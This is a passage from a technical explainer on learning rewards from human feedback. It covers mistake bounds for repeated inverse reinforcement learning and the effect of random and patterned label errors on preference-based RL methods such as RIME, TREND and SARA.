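The theory splits the reward into the person's lasting reward $\theta^*$, which the agent doesn't know, and a reward $R$ for each task, which it does know. The agent should maximise $\theta^* + R$. For a self-driving car, $R$ might reward parking in a particular space, while $\theta^*$ covers courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers. A car that followed only $R$ might park in the right space but block in the cars beside it.

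There are finitely many states, and $\theta^*$ assigns each one a number between −1 and 1. The agent knows exactly how its actions lead from one state to another, so for any policy it can calculate a list $x$ of the share of time the policy spends in each state, with later time counting for less. The policy's value is $(\theta^* + R)\cdot x$, an average reward per step.

In each task, the agent proposes a policy with shares $x$, while the best policy has shares $x^*$. The loss is

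$$\ell = (\theta^* + R)\cdot(x^* - x).$$

If the loss exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon$, the agent has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise the person does nothing. The person only has to notice when the loss is too large, not calculate it.

### Why one task is not enough

A single task can't reveal $\theta^*$, because many rewards fit the same behaviour, as with the Hopper's backflip. Other tasks can rule out many of these rewards, but even the full set of possible tasks determines $\theta^*$ only up to a constant added to every state's reward.

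The shares in $x$ always add up to 1, so adding $c$ to the reward of every state adds $c$ to the value of every policy and leaves their order unchanged. If two rewards $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ by more than a constant, the task reward $R = -\theta'$ distinguishes them. Under $\theta'$, the total reward is then 0 in every state, so all policies are equally good. Under $\theta$, at least two states have different total rewards, so an agent that can either stay in the worse one or move to the better one should move.

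The leftover constant doesn't matter here because tasks never end early. Amin, Jiang and Singh remove it by fixing the reward of one reference state at zero, which leaves $d$ unknown rewards, one for each remaining state.

### When the agent chooses the tasks

An agent that can design its own tasks can find all $d$ numbers by binary search. It uses an environment where the person in each state can either stay there forever or move to the reference state, which is worth 0. The person stays in state $s$ if $\theta^*(s) + R(s)$ is positive and leaves if it is negative. The agent sets $R(s)$, so it can test whether $\theta^*(s)$ is above or below any given number.

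Suppose the true value for some state is 0.3:

| Task | $R(s)$ | $\theta^*(s) + R(s)$ | Person's choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Stay | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Leave | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.075 | Leave | 0.25 to 0.375 |

The midpoint of the final range is 0.3125. After four tasks, the midpoint is always within 0.0625 of the true value, so four tasks are enough for $\epsilon = 0.1$. In general, the agent needs about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations.

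The number of states makes no difference, because the task starts in a random state and the demonstration shows what the person would do in every state. With $d = 10$, each demonstration provides the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, so the four together provide 40. A person is unlikely to demonstrate that much at once, so the result mainly measures how much an ideal demonstration could reveal.

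### When the tasks are imposed

An agent usually has to take its tasks as they come. For this case, the paper uses the ellipsoid algorithm, a method from linear programming. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, here in $d$ dimensions. The argument goes as follows:

1. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains $\theta^*$ and uses its centre $c$ as an estimate. It proposes the policy that would be best if $c$ were correct, so $(c + R)\cdot(x^* - x) \le 0$.
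2. If the person objects, then $(\theta^* + R)\cdot(x^* - x) > \epsilon$.
3. Subtracting the first inequality from the second removes the task reward and gives $(\theta^* - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \epsilon$.
4. So $\theta^*$ lies on a known side of a plane through $c$. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains. By a standard geometric result, the new volume is at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times the old one.
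5. The agent never discards a reward that is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\theta^*$ in every state. A discarded reward $\theta$ has $(\theta - c)\cdot(x^* - x) < 0$, and subtracting this from step 3 gives $(\theta^* - \theta)\cdot(x^* - x) > \epsilon$. Since the shares in $x^*$ and in $x$ each add up to at most 1, $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ must differ by more than $\epsilon/2$ somewhere.
6. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius $\sqrt d$, which encloses all possible rewards. By step 5, every later one contains a ball of radius $\epsilon/4$. (The radius is $\epsilon/4$ rather than $\epsilon/2$ because $\theta^*$ may sit in a corner of the permitted range.) The volume can therefore shrink by a factor of at most $(4\sqrt d/\epsilon)^d$.

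Steps 4 and 6 together limit the number of mistakes $M$:

$$M \le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $220 \times \ln 126.5$, or about 1,065 mistakes, compared with four tasks when the agent chooses. It is larger partly because each mistake is guaranteed to shrink the ellipsoid's volume by only about 4.4%. The cut removes half of the ellipsoid, but the new ellipsoid around the remaining half also covers most of the discarded half.

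The bound limits the number of mistakes, however many tasks the agent faces. If the agent faced a million tasks, the person would have to correct it in at most 1,065 of them. The agent might still never learn $\theta^*$. If every task is the same, for example, it can keep copying the first demonstration and learn almost nothing about what the person would do in other tasks.

Some dependence on $d$ is unavoidable when the agent can't choose the questions. Amin, Jiang and Singh imagine an opponent who asks about one state at a time and sets $R$ so that the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Any agent gets about half of these questions wrong, and each answer halves the range of possible rewards for only one state. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. With $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the proof guarantees only that the agent makes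 at least five mistakes on average, which is far below 1,065.

### Newer bounds

Researchers have since found much tighter bounds for a close relative of this problem, online inverse linear optimisation. In every round, a learner recommends an option from a menu and then sees which option an expert chose, whether or not its recommendation was right. The expert scores options using $d$ fixed weights that the learner doesn't know. The bounds limit how much lower the learner's recommendations score in total than the expert's choices, using the expert's weights, rather than how many mistakes the learner makes.

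*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives an efficient method whose total shortfall after $T$ rounds is of order $d \ln T$. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) keeps the total below a limit of order $d$, however large $T$ is. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowers this limit to order $\sqrt d$, the best possible, but does not show that the calculation can finish in a reasonable time. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) achieves a shortfall below $13\sqrt d$ with an efficient algorithm. These limits apply when the weights and the options are vectors of length at most 1.

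Their proof also works for repeated IRL. The known task reward cancels as it did in step 3, and the agent can skip every task that produces no demonstration. After adjusting for the larger range of $\theta^*$, the total loss from mistakes is at most $12.75d$. Each mistake loses more than $\epsilon$, so the agent makes at most $12.75d/\epsilon$ mistakes. For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 1,275, slightly worse than the ellipsoid bound. For $d = 100$ it is 12,750, while the ellipsoid bound is about 121,000.

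A limit on total shortfall still allows infinitely many tiny mistakes, and Sakaue does not claim that the mistakes stop. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) proves that the learner makes only finitely many mistakes, however small, when the options are lists of whole numbers within a fixed range and some further conditions hold.

### Less control and less to see

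*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also considers an agent that can choose the task reward but not the environment. For example, a delivery robot might be confined to one town but able to ask which route the person would take if a certain street carried a bonus. What the agent can learn depends on how much its possible policies differ in the time they spend in each state. If they don't differ, the agent learns nothing from the person's choice between them.

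The paper measures this variety with a number called the spread, which is small if there is some direction in which the policies hardly differ. With $K$ policies and of the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ well-chosen tasks, the error in each state's reward is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}}.$$

With 11 states and 11 policies, each of which stays in a different state, the spread is $1/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.30, and the error is at most $7.4\epsilon$. To learn every reward to within 0.1, the agent would need a person who objects to losses as small as 0.013. The proof also assumes that an agent with several equally good policies happens to pick the worst one, which it can't do deliberately.

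In another extension, the person judges single runs of the agent instead of whole policies. They object to any action worse than the best one by more than $\epsilon$, then demonstrate what to do from that state, since a demonstration from the start might never reach it. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), which published the paper, noted that this standard could be stricter than the original one, because a bad action in a rarely reached state counts as a mistake even if it barely affects the policy's value. The theorem still holds, because the tasks are arbitrary and a new one can start from the problem state.

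The outcome of a single run is partly random, so the agent averages a batch of mistakes before each cut. The total number of mistakes is then of order $d^2/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, the inequality in the proof requires more than 300,000 mistakes per batch. The theorem's formula gives only 34, which is too few for the proof to work, though correcting it doesn't change how the bound grows. The paper contains no experiments, and another reviewer found it hard to judge whether the approach would be workable in interesting settings.

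### Comparisons as cuts

Gupta and colleagues require only that the expert's choice be at least as good as the learner's recommendation, not that it be the best available. They measure the recommendation's shortfall against that choice. The expert is then in effect comparing two options, and comparisons of clips cut the space of rewards in a similar way.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, distance and height, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. One clip of the Hopper has totals of 3 for distance and 1 for height, and another has totals of 1 and 2. If an error-free rater prefers the first clip, then $3w_1 + w_2 \ge w_1 + 2w_2$, or $2w_1 \ge w_2$. This rules out every pair of weights on one side of a line. With more features, the line becomes a plane, as it did for ranked demonstrations.

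However, the plane always passes through zero instead of through the agent's current estimate. It may miss the remaining region, in which case the answer adds nothing. In repeated IRL, a mistake always gives a plane through the centre of that region, because the agent acted on its estimate and the estimate was wrong. To get equally useful comparisons, a program has to find clips that the remaining candidate rewards rank differently. Planes through zero also can't determine the scale of the reward. In repeated IRL, the known task reward provides that scale.

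The Bradley–Terry loss changes gradually across the plane instead of making a hard cut there, so weights on the wrong side fit worse but remain possible. Suppose raters judge the same pair ten times and prefer the first clip nine times. The loss is lowest when the first clip's total reward exceeds the second's by $\ln 9$, about 2.2. Treating the ten judgments as hard cuts would leave only weights that give both clips exactly the same total.

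### Where the analogy breaks down

The proof of the mistake bound assumes that the agent proposes the best policy for its current reward estimate. In the theory, known dynamics and exact planning guarantee this. Otherwise, step 1 fails, and a mistake doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. A deep reinforcement learning agent may play badly because it hasn't practised enough, however good its reward model is.

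When there are few states, a linear reward can express any reward by using one weight per state. But $d$ is then the number of states, and Atari games have far too many possible screens for a bound that grows with $d^2$ to be useful. The theorem also covers rewards that are weighted sums of features, with $d$ as the number of features, but somebody has to choose the features. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by using a neural network. A comparison still rules out some settings of the network's parameters, but the boundary is curved and the remaining settings may form several separate regions, so an ellipsoid describes them poorly.

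The theory also requires a person who notices every serious mistake and can demonstrate the best policy. Raters who compare clips need neither ability, but they see less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. Amin, Jiang and Singh suggest that a suboptimal policy shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it is suboptimal. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but less so for faults that don't show in short clips, such as the endless Pong volley.

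Finally, repeated IRL carries a person's standards over to new tasks, while the Atari and robot experiments each trained one agent on one task. Even on the same task, a frozen reward model sometimes didn't work for training a second agent. The theory describes the feedback loop, in which an agent acts on its best guess and a person's reaction shows what is wrong with that guess, but its numbers can't be used to estimate how many comparisons a game or a robot will need.

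### Learning from observation alone

Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, found two assumptions of repeated IRL unrealistic for a robot that helps people at home. The user may not be an expert who can demonstrate the right behaviour after each mistake. Also, the robot may know what a task involves without knowing how much the user cares about it. In their version, which they call observational repeated IRL, the robot only watches. The reward in task $i$ is

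$$\theta + k_i R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is known but its weight $k_i$ is not.

Their algorithm looks for small values of $\theta$ under which the user's behaviour scores higher than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. Like the Bradley–Terry loss, it penalises values of $\theta$ that conflict with the data instead of ruling them out, so the problem still has a solution when the user sometimes acts against their own preferences.

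Four students tried it for a week, with about two ten-minute sessions each weekday. A robot showed them a physical therapist's advice, which served as the task reward, and they chose freely among 16 exercises. The algorithm's predictions of how long they would exercise in the next session improved as it saw more sessions. The algorithm also inferred that one participant preferred to stand and liked exercises for the back. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the researchers could check only the predictions. They report no comparison with a simple rule such as predicting each person's average. The robot never acted on what the algorithm had learned, so the study doesn't test how many mistakes such a robot would make.

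### Making hard cuts tolerate errors

With hard cuts, one wrong demonstration can rule out the true reward for good. Suppose the person makes a mistake in the first task of the binary search above and leaves the state that is worth 0.3. The agent concludes that the value lies between −1 and 0. The next three demonstrations are correct and narrow the range to between −0.125 and 0. None of them contradicts the first, so the agent never discovers the error, and further tasks only bring its estimate closer to 0. The ellipsoid algorithm can lose $\theta^*$ in the same way, although the new ellipsoid extends past the cut and may still contain $\theta^*$ if it was close to the cut.

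Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove the same for comparisons in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*. If a program keeps only the rewards that agree with every answer, a single false answer permanently eliminates the true reward. Their method, HSBC, instead collects answers in batches of $N$ comparisons and keeps the rewards that agree with at least $(1-\gamma)N$ answers in each batch, rounded down, where $\gamma$ is the largest share of false answers that the designer expects. With $N = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, a reward must agree with at least eight. The true reward agrees with every correct answer, so in this example it survives as long as no batch contains more than two false ones.

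The rewards in HSBC are neural networks. The program can't describe the whole surviving region, so it searches for 16 networks in that region and uses their average to plan the agent's behaviour. The next batch contains only pairs of clips on which at least 5 of the 16 disagree with the rest. For error-free answers, Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, apart from a much smaller term, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error rate. With random questions, the standard bound grows as $1/\epsilon$. Both bounds also depend on the network's complexity, which can make them very large.

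They compared HSBC with an ensemble of three networks trained on the Bradley–Terry loss. A synthetic rater gave the comparisons, and a program flipped some of them. Higher scores are better, and each figure is an average of five runs:

| Task | Planning with the true reward | Bradley–Terry, no errors | HSBC, no errors | Bradley–Terry, 30% false | HSBC, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 149 | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
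| Walk on two legs | 473 | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Stand up from lying down | 210 | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

False answers hurt HSBC much less, but it used more feedback. The researchers planned for 33% to 60% more batches when 20% of answers were false than when none were. In a separate test with 20% false answers, setting $\gamma$ to zero hurt performance considerably, while setting it too high, at 30%, made little difference.

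The comparison favours HSBC in two ways. The researchers set $\gamma$ to the true error rate, which a designer wouldn't know. They also gave the Bradley–Terry model no allowance for random answers, although Christiano and colleagues had included one in 2017. With that allowance, part of HSBC's advantage might disappear.

The guarantee is also fragile because the limit on false answers must hold in every batch, not just on average. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being false, about a third of batches of ten will contain more than two false answers. Over 80 batches, the true reward will almost certainly fall outside the surviving region at some point. The good results under heavy noise suggest that HSBC only needs to keep a reward close to the true one.

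### Guarantees for random answers

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves guarantees for a rater who answers randomly, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. This brings the theory closer to the 2017 method. The proofs still assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that a reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives.

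The algorithm fits the weights to all the comparisons so far, then adds random noise to them, with more noise in directions that the comparisons have left uncertain. It trains a policy on these altered weights, and the rater compares one run of this policy with one run of the previous policy. The noise makes the agent explore, because each new policy is trained on a slightly different estimate of what the rater wants.

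An ellipsoid appears here as well. It surrounds the fitted weights and, with high probability, contains the true ones. But the program recalculates it from all the comparisons each time, so later answers can outweigh an unlucky early one. Randomness makes learning slower. To find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, one version of the algorithm needs a number of comparisons of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa d^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

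apart from logarithms. Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples this number, whereas in repeated IRL with $d = 10$ it adds only about 152 to the limit on mistakes.

The factor $\kappa$ is large when some choices are almost certain, because a rater who nearly always picks the same clip reveals little about how much better it is. If the largest possible gap between two runs is 5, $\kappa$ is about 150, and if the gap is 10, it is about 22,000. The bound is therefore better evidence of how the number of comparisons needed grows than of how many a real system would use.

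A second version collects many pairs of runs before asking any questions, then picks pairs that differ in ways the earlier questions covered least. Several raters can answer a batch at the same time. On a simulated pole-balancing task with synthetic comparisons, both versions performed about as well as training on the true reward, and the second needed far fewer comparisons. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested harder tasks or used human raters.

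### Is it a cooperative game?

Christiano and colleagues instead call their 2017 method an instance of cooperative IRL. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. In their method, the human's only moves are to state preferences.

This description matches what each party knows, but it gives no guarantee about the number of comparisons needed. Amin, Jiang and Singh also point out that the 2016 theory covers only one environment, so many rewards may still fit the human's behaviour. The 2017 algorithm also isn't designed to solve the game. A robot that solved it would sometimes act to learn what the human wants, while the 2017 policy only maximises the current average of the reward models.

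The game also gives the human a reason to choose actions that teach the robot. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games. In their solutions to larger problems, the human does teach, and the robot gets more reward by interpreting the human's actions as teaching. Both the human's and the robot's behaviour were computed by solving the game, so this doesn't show that real people teach in the same way.

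Some contractors in the 2018 Atari experiments did try to teach, by encouraging promising behaviour, but the reward model was trained as if each choice only indicated which clip contained more reward.

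## How many wrong answers can the method absorb?

A tired contractor sometimes presses the wrong button. This is label noise, because the answer is wrong by the contractor's own standard. Disagreement between two raters who want different things is a separate problem, because neither has made a mistake. The harm from label noise depends on how many answers are wrong, and at least as much on whether the errors follow a pattern.

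### What random errors do to the reward

Suppose a rater gives the opposite of the intended answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the clips show. If the rater would otherwise prefer the first clip with probability $p$, the recorded answers favour it with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

Errors pull every probability towards one half. As long as the error rate $\varepsilon$ is below 50%, no probability crosses one half, so the rater still chooses the better clip more often than the worse one. At 50% the answers contain no information, and above 50% the reward model learns the reverse of what the rater wants.

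The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the gap between the two clips' totals is $\ln(p'/(1-p'))$. For an obvious preference, with $p = 1$, this is $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$:

| Wrong answers | Fitted gap for an obvious preference | Answers needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 25 |

The argument behind the last column uses a tally that goes up by one for each vote for the better clip and down by one for each vote against it. After $n$ answers to a close question, the average lead is proportional to $n(1-2\varepsilon)$, while the random scatter is about $\sqrt n$. For the lead to stand out as clearly as it would without errors, $\sqrt n\,(1-2\varepsilon)$ must stay the same, so $n$ has to grow as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. This is only a rough guide that fits close calls better than obvious ones.

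Wrong answers shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. With 10% of answers wrong, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.78 and a true gap of 5 as 2.1. The estimates keep the correct order but distort the relative sizes of the gaps, which an agent needs to weigh a gamble.

The 2017 allowance for random answers caps the loss from one contrary answer at about 3 and also weakens that answer's pull on the reward. If the predicted totals are 10 and 0 and the rater picks the second clip, the gradient at each step is nearly 1 under the plain formula and less than 0.001 under the adjusted one. With totals of 2 and 0, the gradients are 0.88 and 0.60. The allowance therefore acts as a mild filter that almost removes the effect of answers that are very unlikely under the model. The drawback is that when the model is confident but wrong, the filter almost removes the effect of corrections too.

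### How often raters err, and what it costs

In the 2018 Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5% to 10% of human answers. To measure the effect, they made the synthetic rater err at various rates in runs that used demonstrations and the full schedule of 6,800 comparisons. Error rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare in that game that most pairs of clips are tied, which probably leaves too few informative answers to offset the wrong ones.

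Lee and colleagues built their B-Pref benchmark around simulated raters with different weaknesses. Most of them are variations on one formula, in which the probability of preferring clip $i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^i\Big).$$

With $\beta = 1$, the rater answers randomly in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and a very large $\beta$ removes the randomness. A short-sighted rater has $\gamma = 0.9$, so a step ten places before the end of the clip counts about a third as much as the last one. A careless rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and the right one otherwise. Other simulated raters declare a tie when two clips are about equally good, or skip a pair when both clips are poor.

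Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a rebuilt version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did badly with the random and careless raters. On the four-legged robot, raters who declared ties or skipped pairs produced better results than a rater who always picked the clip with the higher reward.

Later papers often cite B-Pref as evidence that 10% wrong answers can ruin training, which seems to conflict with the Atari result. One likely reason is that Ibarz and colleagues kept the allowance for random answers, while the loss in B-Pref had none. B-Pref did test label smoothing, which changes the recorded answer from (1, 0) to something like (0.95, 0.05), but it didn't help, possibly because answers that contradict a confident model's prediction keep almost all of their influence. Smoothing reduces the gradient from such an answer only from about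 1 to 0.95.

### Filtering out suspect answers

A neural network usually learns the general pattern in its data before it memorises the exceptions, so an answer that still has a high loss after some training is more likely to be wrong. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter based on this to PEBBLE.

The filter has two thresholds. If right answers never have a loss above $\rho$, the model gives each of them a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A wrong answer then has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, and its loss is at least about $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$. RIME sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the answers it trusted in the previous update, and trusts any answer with a loss below

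$$-\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta_t s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The multiplier $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter is lenient at first, when the agent's behaviour is changing and even right answers may surprise the model. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, the threshold starts at 3.2 and ends at 2.2. The program would at first reject answers to which the model gives a probability below 4%, and later those below 11%.

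The upper threshold is fixed at $3\ln 10$, or about 6.9. If the model gives an answer a probability of less than one in 1,000, the program reverses the answer before training on it. It leaves out answers between the two thresholds.

The reward model has to filter the same answers it learns from, and an untrained model can't identify the suspicious ones. RIME therefore trains the reward model to predict PEBBLE's exploration bonus before collecting any comparisons. On the two-legged Walker with 30% wrong answers, PEBBLE scored 431, the filter without this pretraining scored 457, and the full method scored 741.

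Averaged over five error rates up to 30%, RIME beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks and tied on the sixth. It pressed a button successfully in 86% of attempts, against 50% for PEBBLE. But the filter didn't remove the need for more answers:

| Task (basic number of answers) | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 20% wrong, twice the answers | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (500) | 909 | 806 | 894 | 493 | 741 |
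| Quadruped (2,000) | 484 | 400 | 477 | 117 | 301 |
| Press a button (10,000) | 99.9% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

The rough rule predicts that going from 10% to 20% wrong answers requires 1.8 times as many answers, and going from 20% to 30% requires 2.25 times as many. In the two walking tasks, doubling the number of answers almost exactly compensates for the first increase but falls somewhat short for the second. The rule ignores filtering, so the close match may be partly luck.

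Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the Hopper to do backflips, telling them only the aim. Nearly 40% of the students' answers were wrong according to a reward function that experts had written, yet RIME produced repeated backflips from just 100 answers. This is surprising, since 100 answers with 40% random errors should be worth about four perfect ones. The errors were probably not random. The students may have erred mostly on pairs that were about equally good, or they may have had a different idea of a good backflip from the experts, in which case some of the answers counted as wrong were not mistakes.

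### Adding a few demonstrations

A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) instead trains three reward models that select data for one another. From each batch, each model passes the 60% of answers with the lowest loss to the next model, and the third passes its selection to the first. On a hammering task with 40% wrong answers, this worked better than having each model select its own data.

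It also raised the share of right answers in the training data from 60% to about 80%. By the rule above, this makes each remaining answer worth nine times as much, which more than makes up for discarding four in ten. The real gain must be smaller, because the models keep the answers that already match their predictions, and they learn the least from those.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The policy starts by imitating them, and an imitation loss keeps pulling it towards them during reinforcement learning. With 40% of answers wrong, TREND's success rate exceeded 80% on all three robot-arm tasks. On the easiest, pressing a button, PEBBLE failed completely, the three-model filter alone reached about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. PEBBLE with the same demonstration did much worse than TREND, so the demonstration alone wasn't enough.

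Huang and colleagues also replaced the synthetic rater with Gemini-1.5-Flash, a model from 2024. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its answers were wrong, but TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time. An earlier method that used all the answers succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with a demonstration. Both methods struggled on the other two tasks, where up to half of Gemini's answers were wrong. When half the answers are wrong, they are no better than random guesses, so no filter can recover a preference from them.

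### Rewarding resemblance to preferred clips

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, give up the pairwise loss. Their method, SARA, splits the pairs into a pile of preferred clips and a pile of rejected ones, ignoring which clip beat which. A network turns random subsets of each pile into lists of numbers. Training makes the lists from the same pile similar and those from different piles dissimilar. The program then summarises the whole preferred pile as one list, $z^*$, and the reward at time $t$ is

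$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z^*),$$

where $z_t$ represents the agent's behaviour up to that time. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A bad clip that ends up in the preferred pile by mistake has little in common with the others, so it should have little effect on the summary.

Each task had 100 to 500 comparisons, made by people or a program, and the policy learned from recorded behaviour without further practice. Rajaram and colleagues reversed some of the answers at random. Across six tasks, SARA's average score was 78 with 0%, 10% and 20% of answers reversed, and 71 with 40%. The Preference Transformer, which uses the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged 77 with 0% and 10% reversed, 67 with 20% and 61 with 40%.

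SARA is therefore steadier, but not generally better when the answers are good. On one task with many expert recordings and no reversed answers, it scored 80, while the Preference Transformer scored 90 and a method without a reward model scored 108. Splitting the pairs also loses information. When both clips in a pair are terrible, the slightly better one goes into the preferred pile, even if the rater made no mistake. The reward measures resemblance to clips already preferred, so it also seems poorly suited to an agent that starts at random and soon performs better than in its early clips. Rajaram and colleagues have not adapted the method to comparisons that arrive during training.

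### Errors that follow a pattern

Most of these tests reversed answers at random, but people are more likely to err on some pairs than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated raters whose errors depend on what the clips contain:

- Similarity errors become more likely as the two clips become more alike. The program measures likeness directly or after compressing each clip with a neural network.
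- Magnitude errors depend on how much the clips differ in some feature, such as the size of the torques. The idea is that violent movements look unstable and confuse the rater.
- Margin errors fall on the pairs for which the reward model's two predicted totals are closest.
- Hybrid errors combine the margin rule with similarity or magnitude.
- Adversarial errors are the false answers that the reward model finds most plausible, chosen to slip past RIME's filter.

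They tested error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on three walking or running robots and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs of each. On the walking and running tasks, RIME scored lower with patterned errors than with the same number of random ones in 65 of 96 comparisons, including 20 of the 24 at a 10% error rate. Hybrid errors were usually the worst. Magnitude errors were often easier than random ones, perhaps because large torques made the false answers easy to recognise.

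Random errors are easy to spot because they are surrounded by right answers about similar pairs. Suppose 20% of all answers are wrong. If the errors are random, right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one for every kind of pair. But if all the errors fall on the quarter of pairs in which the clips look alike, 80% of the answers about those pairs are wrong. The reward model therefore learns the false preference as if it were real, and collecting more answers only makes it more certain. The false answers then have a low loss, so the right answers look like the errors.

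Margin errors get past the filter for a different reason. If the model gives each clip a probability near 50% of being preferred, either answer has a loss of about 0.69. In the earlier example, RIME's threshold never fell below 2.2, so the filter would accept all of these errors.

The scores on Half-Cheetah show how badly this can go:

| Kind of error | RIME, 20% wrong | PEBBLE, 20% wrong | RIME, 40% wrong | PEBBLE, 40% wrong |
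|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 555 | 584 | 309 | 234 |
| Magnitude | 594 | 534 | 114 | 135 |
| Similarity | 568 | 539 | 270 | 231 |
| Margin | 455 | 488 | 2 | 188 |
| Similarity and margin | 508 | 634 | 0 | 280 |

With 40% margin errors, the agent trained with the filter learned almost nothing, while PEBBLE, which has no filter, still learned to run slowly. A filter can do harm here by throwing out some right answers and reversing others.

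Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. They compared RIME with three such methods, PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, the last of which lets the reward model label extra pairs by itself. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on Half-Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, RIME would fail to come first in 75% of cases, so it did better than that on Walker and Quadruped. In the published averages for patterned errors, RIME was ahead of PEBBLE in 24 of 28 settings on Quadruped, 20 of 28 on Walker and 10 of 28 on Half-Cheetah. So filtering often did worse than no filtering, but mostly on Half-Cheetah. On the three robot-arm tasks, RIME was ahead of PEBBLE in 39 of 48 settings.

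Some of the simulated errors are also harsher than real ones. In the margin test, the program answers all of the closest pairs wrongly, whereas a person who couldn't tell the clips apart would guess right half the time. No people took part, so the study shows what patterned errors could do but not how common they are.

Tests with AI raters suggest that similarity errors are realistic and sometimes do little harm. Li and colleagues asked three Qwen2.5-VL models, which read images and text, to compare pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. The smallest model was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly when the pole stood at nearly the same angle in both pictures. The agent scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of answers was wrong at random. Confusing two nearly equal states does little harm because their true rewards hardly differ. On a harder task, pushing a football into a goal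 with a robot arm, the models were wrong 30% to 46% of the time, and no agent succeeded with either kind of error.

A designer who knows which pairs cause the errors can simply give those pairs less weight. Li and colleagues did this with comparisons of similar clips on Walker with similarity errors, and it consistently beat plain RIME when they also knew the error rate. When they didn't know it, training only on the half of the pairs least likely to be wrong still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. The "can't tell" button from 2017 partly achieves the same effect without a model of the errors, provided that raters notice when they are guessing. PB² instead makes the clips easier to tell apart by taking them from agents that behave differently.

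### When irrational behaviour is informative

Systematic errors can even make a person's reward easier to infer, if the program inferring it has an accurate model of those errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who planned badly in eight ways, such as looking only a few steps ahead or overestimating their control over chance events. A program was given an exact model of how they planned and inferred their reward from their behaviour. In 20 small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at the right strength, led to better inferences than perfect planning did. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

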